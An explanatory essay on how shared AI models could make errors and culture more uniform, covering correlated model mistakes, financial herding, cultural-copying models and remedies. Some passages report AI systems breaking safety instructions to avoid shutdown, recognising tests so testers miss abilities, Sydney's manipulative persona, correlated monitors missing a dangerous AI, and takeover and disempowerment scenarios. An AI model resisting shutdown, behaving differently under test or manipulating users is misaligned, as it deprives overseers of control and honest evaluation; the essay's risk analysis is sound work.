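Suppose five banks each consult a different AI adviser, and each adviser is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 times in 10 million. Now suppose each adviser is still wrong 5% of the time, but a fifth of its errors come from a shared cause, such as a mistake in text that all five learned from. This cause makes all five wrong together 1% of the time, even though their other errors are still independent.

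| Advisers wrong | Independent errors | A fifth of errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| One | 20.4% | 17.0% |
| Two | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Three or four | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

The average number of wrong advisers is 0.25 with or without the shared cause, and the shared cause makes it slightly more likely that all five are right. But it also makes it about 32,000 times as likely that all five are wrong. Testing each adviser separately would not reveal this difference, because each would have an error rate of 5% in both cases.

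### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Monoculture can also do harm without a rare disaster. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can lower the quality of ordinary decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. Welfare means the total quality of the two people hired.

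The theorem further assumes that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. It also assumes that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Under these assumptions, however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer whatever the other did, even though both would do better if both kept their recruiters. When both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas with its own recruiter it would often get that recruiter's first choice.

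The loss from sharing an algorithm can be very small. In one example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, with errors that follow a standard model of noisy rankings. If an algorithm does so 60% of the time, each firm gains by using it. But when both use it, their hires are worth 12.36 in total on average, compared with 12.41 when both use recruiters. If the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, the firms do better in total by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern average quality, but a catastrophe would come from the rare cases in which everyone fails together.

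### How often models are wrong together

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. If that pattern continues, AI systems will make fewer errors as they improve, but the errors that remain will be more alike.

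A later test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time.

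Some of this agreement has innocent explanations. A cleverly worded wrong option can mislead people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will seem to share an error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically depending on how independent models are assumed to behave and which models and questions are chosen. The 60% figure also cannot be used directly in the example of the five advisers, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

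*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring joint failure. All 37 models it tested missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Those questions may just have been hard. If a bank's five AI advisers all fail on the same hard case, the bank is no better protected than if it had one, whatever the reason. But if human experts would fail on that case too, the AI has added no new danger.

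### What financial regulators have found

Finance is a useful test because regulators already watch for firms that make the same mistake. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which many lenders use the same model components or data and so misjudge the same risks. When the loans went bad, several important banks would lose money together and cut their lending. The Bank compares this to the 2008 crisis, when firms collectively mispriced risk and helped fuel a debt bubble. AI traders with similar strategies might also all sell at once, driving prices down further. But the Bank notes that AI could help firms manage their risks, and that more customised investments could make markets move together less.

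So far, these are mostly warnings about the future. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from one of the Bank's deputy governors to a parliamentary committee, reported that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system. It also said that the risks could grow rapidly, and that the Bank was working on simulations of when AI traders might behave like a herd. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (Financial Stability Board, 2025) found that few of the authorities surveyed in 19 jurisdictions collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Regulators could therefore miss early signs of herding.

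Uniformity is only one of financial regulators' concerns about AI. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025) lists it third among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of herd-like trading by AI models, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. In the Fed's survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk, but they cited cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slowed.

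Simulations suggest that some other AI systems may be more prone to herding than language models. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a fund. Simple programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Language models never did so in that case, but when the fund's condition was middling they behaved unpredictably and failed to coordinate. Models that give similar answers to exam questions or creative requests may still act differently when the right decision depends on what others will do.

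### The CrowdStrike outage

The danger of depending on one system is easier to measure in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the failure disrupted banks, ports and emergency services. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects spread widely because many of those devices ran critical services. According to CrowdStrike's *To Our Customers and Partners*, the fault did not affect Mac or Linux machines, so variety in operating systems limited the damage.

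Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%), using internet scans built to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The internet scans could not show how many patients were harmed.

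This failure was worldwide, but it was impossible to overlook, and civilisation recovered within days. If a medical model recommended a slightly wrong dose in every hospital, doctors might take months to notice, and comparing results between hospitals would not help if they had all followed the same advice. The mispricing before 2008 was more like this, because the damage built up while business seemed normal.

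### Whether more varied systems would be safer

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas a hundred different models might need a hundred corrections. By contrast, staff had to install CrowdStrike's fix by hand on each affected computer, even though the company produced it quickly. Correcting a model also does not recover money already lent to the wrong borrowers. Any channel that can deliver a correction to everyone can also deliver a new fault just as fast, as happened with CrowdStrike's update.

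Varied systems may also cause more harm in total if they are less accurate. Suppose the five banks could replace their advisers with ones that err independently but are wrong 10% of the time. The average number of wrong advisers would double, from 0.25 to 0.5, while the chance of total failure would fall from 1% to 0.001%. If the harm from each error just adds up, the switch would double the average harm. It becomes worthwhile only if five simultaneous failures do at least six times as much harm as five separate ones. That is unlikely for film recommendations but quite plausible for banks or power grids, where each institution relies on the others to keep working.

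Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated job market. Firms using language models made their best hires when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Firms made their worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But the applicants who found jobs were better matched under that arrangement, because the applicants it ranked highest received many offers and could choose among them. In another simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by models picked at random. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random and independently. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates.

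Developers may sometimes be able to get variety without giving up accuracy. Many models can be equally accurate overall while disagreeing about particular cases, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often such models are wrong together. Buying models from several companies is a cruder way to reduce shared mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how varied a group of models is.

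Institutions also have checks besides their AI advisers. Banks have auditors and regulators, and hospitals have procedures for working without computers, although Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to use them. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Stability Board, told regulators that banks should prepare for simultaneous disruption across many firms and be able to rebuild their systems from scratch (Hindustan Times, *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*). Britain has rules for supervising technology suppliers that the financial system depends on, but by April 2026 the government had not applied them to any company.

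A check helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the system it is checking. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. Shared errors may therefore be a risk factor for existential catastrophe. If developers relied on several similar models to detect a dangerous AI system, all of them could miss it because of the same error.

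### Shared decisions and shared culture

Cultural diversity does not prevent systems from making the same mistake. Banks in Brazil, Egypt and Japan could all use one faulty credit model while their customers kept their own languages, religions and views on marriage. A culturally uniform world could still run its hospitals on several independent systems. The two problems also need different remedies. Preserving languages does not correct a faulty software update. Hospitals are protected by backups that fail under different conditions, even if everyone who works there has the same opinions.

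The two kinds of sameness can still have the same cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on their knowledge of 300 writing systems and found that they erred in the same direction on the same features. The study attributes this to training material that all such models share. Similar training data may therefore both narrow the picture of the world's cultures that people get from models and lead those models to make the same mistakes. But the narrowing need not cause the shared mistakes, and preventing one would not necessarily prevent the other.

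Viewpoint diversity matters more when someone has to notice a mistake. Before 2008, enough people in finance made the same misjudgement to cause collective mispricing, without using language models. If loan officers, auditors and regulators all learned to assess risk from similar language models, they might again find the same wrong answer reasonable. This gives some support to the concern about losing cultural diversity, but only for the range of professional judgement among people who oversee critical systems. Institutions could protect that range by having some of those people form their own opinions before they see a model's answer, even if tastes, customs and moral views elsewhere continued to converge.

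## What keeps culture varied

People copy most of their phrases, customs and opinions from others, but occasionally invent new ones. Copying reduces variety, because a custom disappears when its last few followers fail to pass it on. Invention restores some of that variety. Biologists worked out how the two processes balance for genes, and archaeologists now use the same equations to study how customs spread.

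### The balance between copying and invention

In one model of culture, N people each have one way of greeting strangers. In every round, each person either copies a randomly chosen member of the previous round or, with probability μ, invents a greeting that nobody has used before. Researchers call this model neutral because no greeting is better or more attractive than another.

Let F be the chance that two randomly chosen people use the same greeting. They can match only if neither has just invented a greeting, which has probability (1 − μ)². In that case, they copied the same person with probability 1/N, and so match. Otherwise they copied two different people, who matched with probability F. In the long run F stops changing, so F = (1 − μ)²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)F]. When μ is small, F is close to 1/(1 + 2Nμ). *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* (Premo and Tostevin, 2016) applies an equivalent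 formula to the customs of hunter-gatherers.

If people invent a greeting 1% of the time and otherwise copy from 10,000 others, the chance that two of them use the same greeting, F, is only 0.5%. If they copy from 50 others, F rises to 50%. The effective number of greetings, measured as 1/F to give extra weight to common ones, falls from 201 to 2. F cannot reach 100% while people keep inventing, so some diversity always remains, but it can be very little. To restore the original variety with only 50 sources, people would have to invent a greeting about 55% of the time.

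*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) shows that when only some people serve as role models for everyone else, cultural variety depends on the number of role models rather than the size of the population. A billion people who all learn from the same 50 sources lose variety through chance as fast as a village of 50.

Language models could reduce the number of sources even if people still learned mostly from each other. The table applies the formula to 10,000 people who invent 1% of the time. In this calculation, each AI model copies one person's answer from the previous round and gives it to everyone who asks.

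| What people copy | Effective number of sources | Chance that two people match | Effective number of variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one another | 10,000 | 0.5% | 201 |
| One AI model 10% of the time, otherwise one another | 99 | 34% | 3 |
| Ten independent AI models 1% of the time each, otherwise one another | 910 | 5% | 19 |
| Fifty sources and nothing else | 50 | 50% | 2 |

A single model with a tenth of the influence has such a large effect because two people both consult it 1% of the time, whereas without it they would copy the same person only 0.01% of the time. This assumes that the model gives everyone the same answer, which is an extreme assumption. It is roughly true of requests for a metaphor about time, where most answers named a river, but on many other questions a model's answers vary, so it acts like many sources and reduces variety less. *Effective population size* calculations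 also usually treat one custom at a time, and simulations in *Cultural linkage* show that variety falls further when people copy several traits as a package. For example, someone who takes a whole wedding plan from a chatbot copies the menu, the music and the vows together.

The same equation can be used to estimate how quickly variety would disappear and return. If the number of sources drops from 10,000 to 50, half of the eventual loss happens within about 17 rounds. If the 10,000 sources then come back, half of the recovery takes about 34 rounds, because it depends on people inventing new things. A round might last a few months for slang but a generation for marriage customs, in which case half of the recovery would take more than 800 years. Variety always recovers in this model because people never lose the ability to invent, but they rarely reinvent the customs that disappeared.

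Where people learn a custom also affects how long its variety lasts. Premo and Tostevin simulated 25 groups of foragers that copied two customs from each other. Groups could observe one custom only at each other's home bases, and the other at temporary camps as well. The custom seen only at home bases stayed more varied. Deffner and colleagues found that rare variants survive longer when people learn mainly from their neighbours. Habits that children learn at home and that few people would ask a chatbot about should therefore converge more slowly than how people write cover letters.

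### Whether people avoid sounding like AI

People often consider how common something is when deciding whether to copy it. Deffner and colleagues represent this by raising each variant's share of the population to a power θ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose 80% of people use one greeting and 20% use another. If θ is 1.5, people favour whatever is common, and the rarer greeting falls to 11% in the next round. If θ is 0.5, they favour whatever is rare, and the rarer greeting rises to 33%. A widespread taste for the unusual can therefore keep a culture varied even when people have few sources.

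The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi said in a September 2026 Nature feature that culture resists homogenisation. According to *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a report on the feature in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, it does so because people want to be distinctive, and want this more when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's.

Writers can quickly drop words that become known as typical of AI. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then began to decline in April 2024, within weeks of studies that identified such words as typical of AI. Geng and Trotta think scientists noticed the words' bad reputation and started to remove them. Other researchers had attributed the decline to OpenAI's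 GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta point out that the model came out in May and would have taken longer still to affect published abstracts.

Most words that AI favours have not declined in this way. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues tracked 14,484 words through the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words became significantly more common and stayed so, while another 71, about 8% of all the words that rose, had fallen back by 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues think changes to the models partly explain these declines. In journals from the publisher MDPI, "underscore" and related forms appeared in 0.8% of articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). Geng and Trotta found that "significant" also kept rising, probably because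 it is too ordinary a word to arouse suspicion.

It is also unclear how much readers penalize writers for using such words. In an exploratory experiment for *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), participants grew wary of abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, but the overall results were inconclusive.

Avoiding a word does not necessarily add variety. If every scientist who used to write "delve" now writes "explore", their abstracts are as alike as before. Writers can also remove signs of AI by telling the model to avoid telltale words, yet still accept its choice of what to argue. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four such words, it used them less often but did not stop altogether.

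Shared assumptions are much harder to notice than shared words. If a model nearly always advises people to compromise in family quarrels, each user sees only their own advice, which seems sensible. Somebody would have to compare the advice that many people received to discover the pattern, which is difficult because the conversations are private. The desire to be distinctive leads people to change visible things within months, but it may hardly affect the beliefs and values that matter most to the argument about catastrophe.

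People also do not always want to be different. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* compares how quickly musicians abandoned popular samples (reused pieces of earlier recordings) with simulations of neutral copying, conformity and a taste for novelty. Conformity fitted best, although one might expect musicians who sample to prize unusual sources.

### Whether science has narrowed

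Scientists adopted language models early, so their papers might show whether a change in wording spreads to ideas. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much randomly paired papers differed in their words and technical terms. In physics and mathematics, the average difference hardly changed after 2022. In computer science it shrank, but it had been shrinking for years as researchers concentrated on deep learning, and the decline seems to have slowed since 2021.

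Health and life sciences at first appeared to narrow sharply just after ChatGPT's release. Most of this came from publishers adding the same standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles to every article. Once Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these stock phrases, the trend was much closer to that in physics and mathematics. The trend in the variety of words within papers did not change in 2022 in any field.

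By contrast, the Science and Technology Daily article describes a study of more than 400,000 papers, which found that scientists' work became more alike in content and style after ChatGPT's release. Stock phrases could distort this comparison too, so it would be useful to know how much of the increase in similarity remains without them.

The results from the larger collection are some evidence against a rapid narrowing of science, but they cover only topics and vocabulary. Two random papers share so little that their difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is always close to 1. If malaria researchers all began to favour the same explanation for a treatment's failure, the overall score might not change. Many of the papers published by 2025 also came from projects begun before scientists used language models to choose research questions.

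### New cultures and wider choice

Acerbi also argues from the history of globalisation that small new cultures have kept forming even as some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have fallen. These new cultures add variety that a count of surviving languages misses. But Acerbi doesn't say how fast they form, so we cannot tell whether they make up for the losses. A fan community or an online subculture may also differ from its neighbours in far fewer ways than peoples with separate languages differ from each other. The insular religious groups in Hanson's forecast differ more deeply, because they keep their own rules about family life.

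Cowen explains how contact between cultures can create variety as well as destroy it. Large markets support tastes that small ones can't. If one person in 100,000 loves Indonesian gamelan music, a country of 5 million has 50 fans, too few to support an orchestra, but the world has about 80,000. New materials and techniques also start new traditions. The Inuit of Canada did little large-scale sculpture until an outsider introduced them to soapstone carving in 1948, and income from the carvings has since helped them keep many of their older ways. The Ndebele of South Africa are known for beadwork, but the beads first came from what is now the Czech Republic.

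The most powerful exporter of culture does not always take over. When Cowen wrote, domestic music had 96% of the market in India, 81% in Egypt and 73% in Brazil. Hollywood did much better abroad with action films than with comedies, which depend more on local knowledge.

The result is that countries become "commonly diverse", a phrase from Cowen's 2002 book quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2012). The simulations by Deffner and colleagues support part of this. When two separate populations exchanged even a few members, each ended up with more variants than it would have had alone, and further exchange added little.

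Cowen accepts that some small cultures will not survive the process. Their art depends on what he calls an ethos, a shared outlook that gives a people confidence in its own way of doing things. Outside influences can weaken this ethos. Tahitians, for example, largely gave up making fine bark cloth once Western goods became cheaper or more prestigious. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the book in *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), was only half convinced, because Cowen never defines the diversity that is supposed to increase.

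Cowen's argument fits language models less well than it fits trade. A shop that sells Inuit carvings and Cuban records offers work by people who learned their crafts in different places. A chatbot can describe these traditions and introduce a curious user to them faster than a shop can, but users who do not ask for anything unusual tend to get much the same answer. Contact between cultures also widens choice only while the cultures differ, so if they became alike, later generations would have less to exchange.

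### Whether standardised ideas are easier to combine

*A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) accepts that AI makes ideas within each field more alike, but argues that the same standardisation can make ideas easier to combine across fields. Specialists develop vocabularies that outsiders cannot follow, so useful ideas stay in the field where they began. A language model can restate those ideas in common terms. Ghafouri imagines a city planner who asks a model to explain underground fungal networks as though they were a transit system, and gets ideas about backup routes from the answer.

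Suppose there are ten fields with 100 ideas each, which makes 450,000 possible pairs of ideas from different fields. If AI reduces each field to 50 ideas, 112,500 pairs remain, a quarter as many. People would then have to explore more than four times as large a share of what remains to examine more pairs than before. If they explored 1% before and 5% afterwards, they would examine 5,625 pairs, up from 4,500, but they could never examine a pair that included one of the lost ideas.

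Ghafouri sets out three conditions for success. AI has to translate between fields and save people effort by summarising unfamiliar material, and people have to question, select and rework the results. He suggests multiplying measures of the three, so that if people do none of the reworking, the benefit is zero however good the AI is.

Some of the experiments he cites fit this account. In chains where each participant built on the last one's work, novelty declined over time when all the participants were AI systems, but rose when people and AI worked together. In simulations, AI agents increased variety in uniform environments and reduced it in varied ones. If that holds more widely, AI's homogenizing effect would weaken as culture became more uniform, which would help to limit the loss of diversity.

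The third condition is the doubtful one. In the first half of his paper, Ghafouri explains that people tend to accept what a model gives them because checking it takes effort, the text already looks finished, and a first draft makes alternatives harder to imagine. He also cites a field study in which professionals rarely made more than minor edits to AI drafts. Some people do use models in the active way his theory needs, but most may not unless an employer or teacher requires it.

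### Training and prompting models for variety

The easiest technical remedy is to raise the temperature, so that a model picks less likely words more often. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this makes answers more varied, but still more clustered than people's. The extra variety may not be useful either. In Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, the political scientist Henry Farrell discusses a model that learned chess from the games of moderately skilled players. At low temperatures it played better than they did, because it avoided their individual blunders. Higher temperatures brought blunders back without adding many promising new moves. Farrell argues that a culture needs mistakes that lead somewhere interesting, and that models' mistakes tend to be repetitive.

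Developers can instead reward variety during training. DARLING, a method that researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2025, rewards quality and diversity together. In a simplified version, a model writes eight equally good metaphors about time, seven that mention a river and one that mentions a thief. The training program multiplies each metaphor's quality score by the share of the other seven that differ from it. That share is one-seventh for each river metaphor and one for the thief metaphor, so the thief metaphor gets seven times the reward. The researchers reported that models trained with DARLING gave better and more varied answers than models trained for quality alone, in both creative writing and competition mathematics.

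Prompts can have a similar effect without retraining. Verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, means asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. A model asked for one joke tends to give its most typical joke, but a model asked for a range has to include less typical ones. In creative writing, this method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Researchers at Meta and MIT had models first identify the type of task and then choose a suitable prompt, such as a request for several ways to solve an algebra problem.

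These methods could weaken homogenisation quickly, since a company can change a training reward or a hidden prompt for all its users at once. But a model that offers five ideas adds little variety if most users choose the first. Developers also have to make sure they reward different ideas and not just different wording. And random variety suits poems and gift ideas, but not advice on drug doses.

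For contested questions, some researchers have proposed pluralistic alignment, which means training models to serve people with conflicting values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described several forms of it in 2024. If 60% of people favour a policy and 40% oppose it, a model could present both positions to everyone, argue for whichever position a user requests, or argue for the policy with 60% of users and against it with the other 40%. Standard post-training can turn the same split into near-unanimous answers, and Sorensen and colleagues found signs that it does make models match the range of human answers less well. The third option would avoid that near-unanimity, but a user who wants advice may object to an answer chosen at random, and developers would have to choose whose opinions the proportions represent. Presenting both positions avoids the random choice, but somebody still has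 to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include.

### Competing models

Competition helps if it adds independent sources. In the calculation with 10,000 people, dividing one model's influence among ten independent models cut the chance of a match from 34% to 5%. If the ten always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 34%. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* points out that combining several models may do little for diversity because models from different companies are already so alike.

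Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers the models learned in training, make it easier to add a source that differs from the others. A university, church or language community can download one and retrain it on its own texts at a small fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. It can also keep using an old version after the developer replaces it, so a change at one company does not reach everyone. However, retrained models keep much of what the original learned. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, and the Chinese models Haslett and colleagues tested still answered moral surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people.

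Market forces may not favour variety either, since companies compete to give answers that most people like. But a model for speakers of a small language or members of a minority faith can survive without a mass market if a government or the community pays for it.

### Company rules and personalised answers

Companies also give their models instructions about influencing people. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that, because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and to present the main perspectives fairly when a question is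 contested.

Such rules could reduce deliberate or careless persuasion across many conversations at once. But a model can follow them and still make people more alike. If millions of people receive the same balanced summary of a debate, they may come to see the same two positions as the only sensible ones. A developer may also not realise that some of its model's assumptions are contested. Because the rules only cover how models behave, outsiders would still need to measure whether users' opinions stay varied.

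Personalisation could preserve a wide range of views across a population. A model that remembers a user's background, beliefs and style can give that person different answers from everyone else, and some researchers advise users to supply such details so that their writing stays distinctive. But personalisation could also reinforce each person's false beliefs, as sycophantic chatbots can. In the experiments on problem solving, groups did best when they kept some distance from one another but still exchanged ideas, and personalisation provides only the distance. Developers could have a model adapt its tone and examples to each user while still raising the strongest objections to that user's opinions, though people may prefer a model that agrees with them.

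## How the risk compares with other AI risks

How much effort these remedies deserve depends partly on the other risks from AI. An engineered virus can kill people whatever they believe, and an AI system with goals its developers never intended could disable anyone who tried to stop it. Homogenisation harms people only through what they think and do, so more has to go wrong before it ends in catastrophe. But its first stage has already begun, since models are changing how people write.

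### Severity, speed and evidence

The evidence for other AI risks also mostly concerns their early stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and groups linked to governments have used AI in real cyberattacks. Models have become better at recognising when somebody is testing them, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

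The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) adds that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The panel warns that such concentration could help authoritarians take control.

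The table compares these risks by the worst outcome each could plausibly lead to. The entries are rough judgements.

| Risk | Severity | Speed | Reversibility | Evidence so far | Extra conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Lasting partial loss; existential only with lock-in | Years to generations | Good while people can still dissent | Strong for style, moderate for ideas, weak for values | Values converge worldwide and something prevents recovery |
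| Misaligned AI | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Days to years | Very poor once AI can resist correction | Misbehaviour in tests and some real use | AI becomes able to overpower people and safeguards fail |
| AI-enabled pandemic | Global catastrophe, possibly extinction | Weeks to years | Survivors could probably rebuild | Models may help novices; past pandemics show the harm | Somebody makes and releases a virus that health services cannot contain |
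| AI-enabled cyberattack | Usually recoverable; global catastrophe at worst | Minutes to weeks | Usually good | Attackers already use AI | Vital services fail for a long time and backups fail too |
| Concentration of power | Permanent tyranny | Months to decades | Poor if rulers control AI police and armies | Many past dictatorships; few AI developers | A group seizes control and keeps it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly extinction | Years to decades | Poor once institutions no longer need people | Mostly theoretical | AI replaces most human work and people fail to coordinate |

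The last column explains most of the difference in how seriously people take these risks. Extinction is permanent by definition, but someone who fears homogenisation needs a separate argument that nobody could undo the harm. Homogenisation would most plausibly become permanent through another risk in the table, such as a government using AI to keep itself in power. People in a very uniform world could still change their views if they had free elections, a free press and competing states.

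People have longer to respond to a slow cultural change than to a virus, but they get no warning when it begins, and each generation may regard the variety it grew up with as normal.

### Catastrophes with and without a decisive moment

Ord's *The Precipice* treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause one through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock brings about a collapse it cannot recover from. She calls this an accumulative risk, and distinguishes it from a decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

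The final shock can be fairly ordinary. Suppose only a once-in-1,000-years disaster could bring down a society's food and power supplies. The chance of one over 50 years is about 5%. If years of smaller damage left the society unable to withstand even a once-in-100-years disaster, the chance of collapse over the same period would be about 40%, even though disasters were no more frequent.

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where five kinds of harm combine: manipulation, threats to security, surveillance that destroys trust, economic instability and violations of rights. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible.

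Homogenisation is not one of the five harms. The manipulation in this scenario partly has the opposite effect, because it isolates each person in a bubble of personalised propaganda. Sameness could still help to weaken a society, for instance if its institutions shared the same blind spots. It would then contribute to a catastrophe that it could not cause alone. Nobody has measured whether, or by how much, a loss of viewpoint diversity reduces the size of the shock that a society can survive.

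### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control of civilisation. This could happen without a sudden takeover or a collapse, even while the economy grows and crime falls.

They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems could not function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of national income, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and enforced the law, other governments might become less responsive too.

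Like Hanson's theory, the cultural part of the argument starts from the idea that competition between communities used to limit how harmful a custom could become. Kulveit and colleagues add that ideas have always needed human hosts, so even a murderous ideology needed enough living believers to sustain it. AI could remove both limits because it is the first technology that can create, spread and select ideas without people.

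For example, suppose a harmful ideology would lose 20% of its reach in each generation if only people spread it, because it makes their lives worse. AI systems do not suffer from it, and if only they spread it, its reach would grow by 10%. If the overall change is an average of these two rates, weighted by how much of the spreading each group does, the ideology grows once AI does more than two-thirds of the spreading, even if people like it no better than before.

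Kulveit and colleagues' real example is much milder. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or manipulative. Users posted the conversations online and newspapers wrote about them, so later models were trained on text about Sydney. Other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

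AI could also make culture change faster. It could test vast numbers of stories and slogans to find those that best exploit human weaknesses. People learned to recognise spam slowly, and they could have less time to learn to resist these messages.

This process could happen even as culture became more diverse. If a thousand communities of AI systems, each with its own art, jargon and moral code, competed for computing power, culture would by most measures be more diverse than before. But the moral codes that spread would be those that AI systems copied most readily or that helped their communities win resources, whether or not people benefited. Selection depends on variety, so having many competing AI cultures might even speed up the drift away from human interests.

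Human culture could flourish at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach larger audiences, yet their cultures have little influence over the states where these peoples live. A rich and varied human culture could have just as little influence over a civilisation run by AI.

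A uniform culture doesn't necessarily disempower people either. If everyone shared the same tastes and opinions but people still did the work, paid the taxes and served in the army, institutions would still need them. Rios-Sialer describes the cumulative narrowing of people's imagination as gradual disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment depends on machines replacing people.

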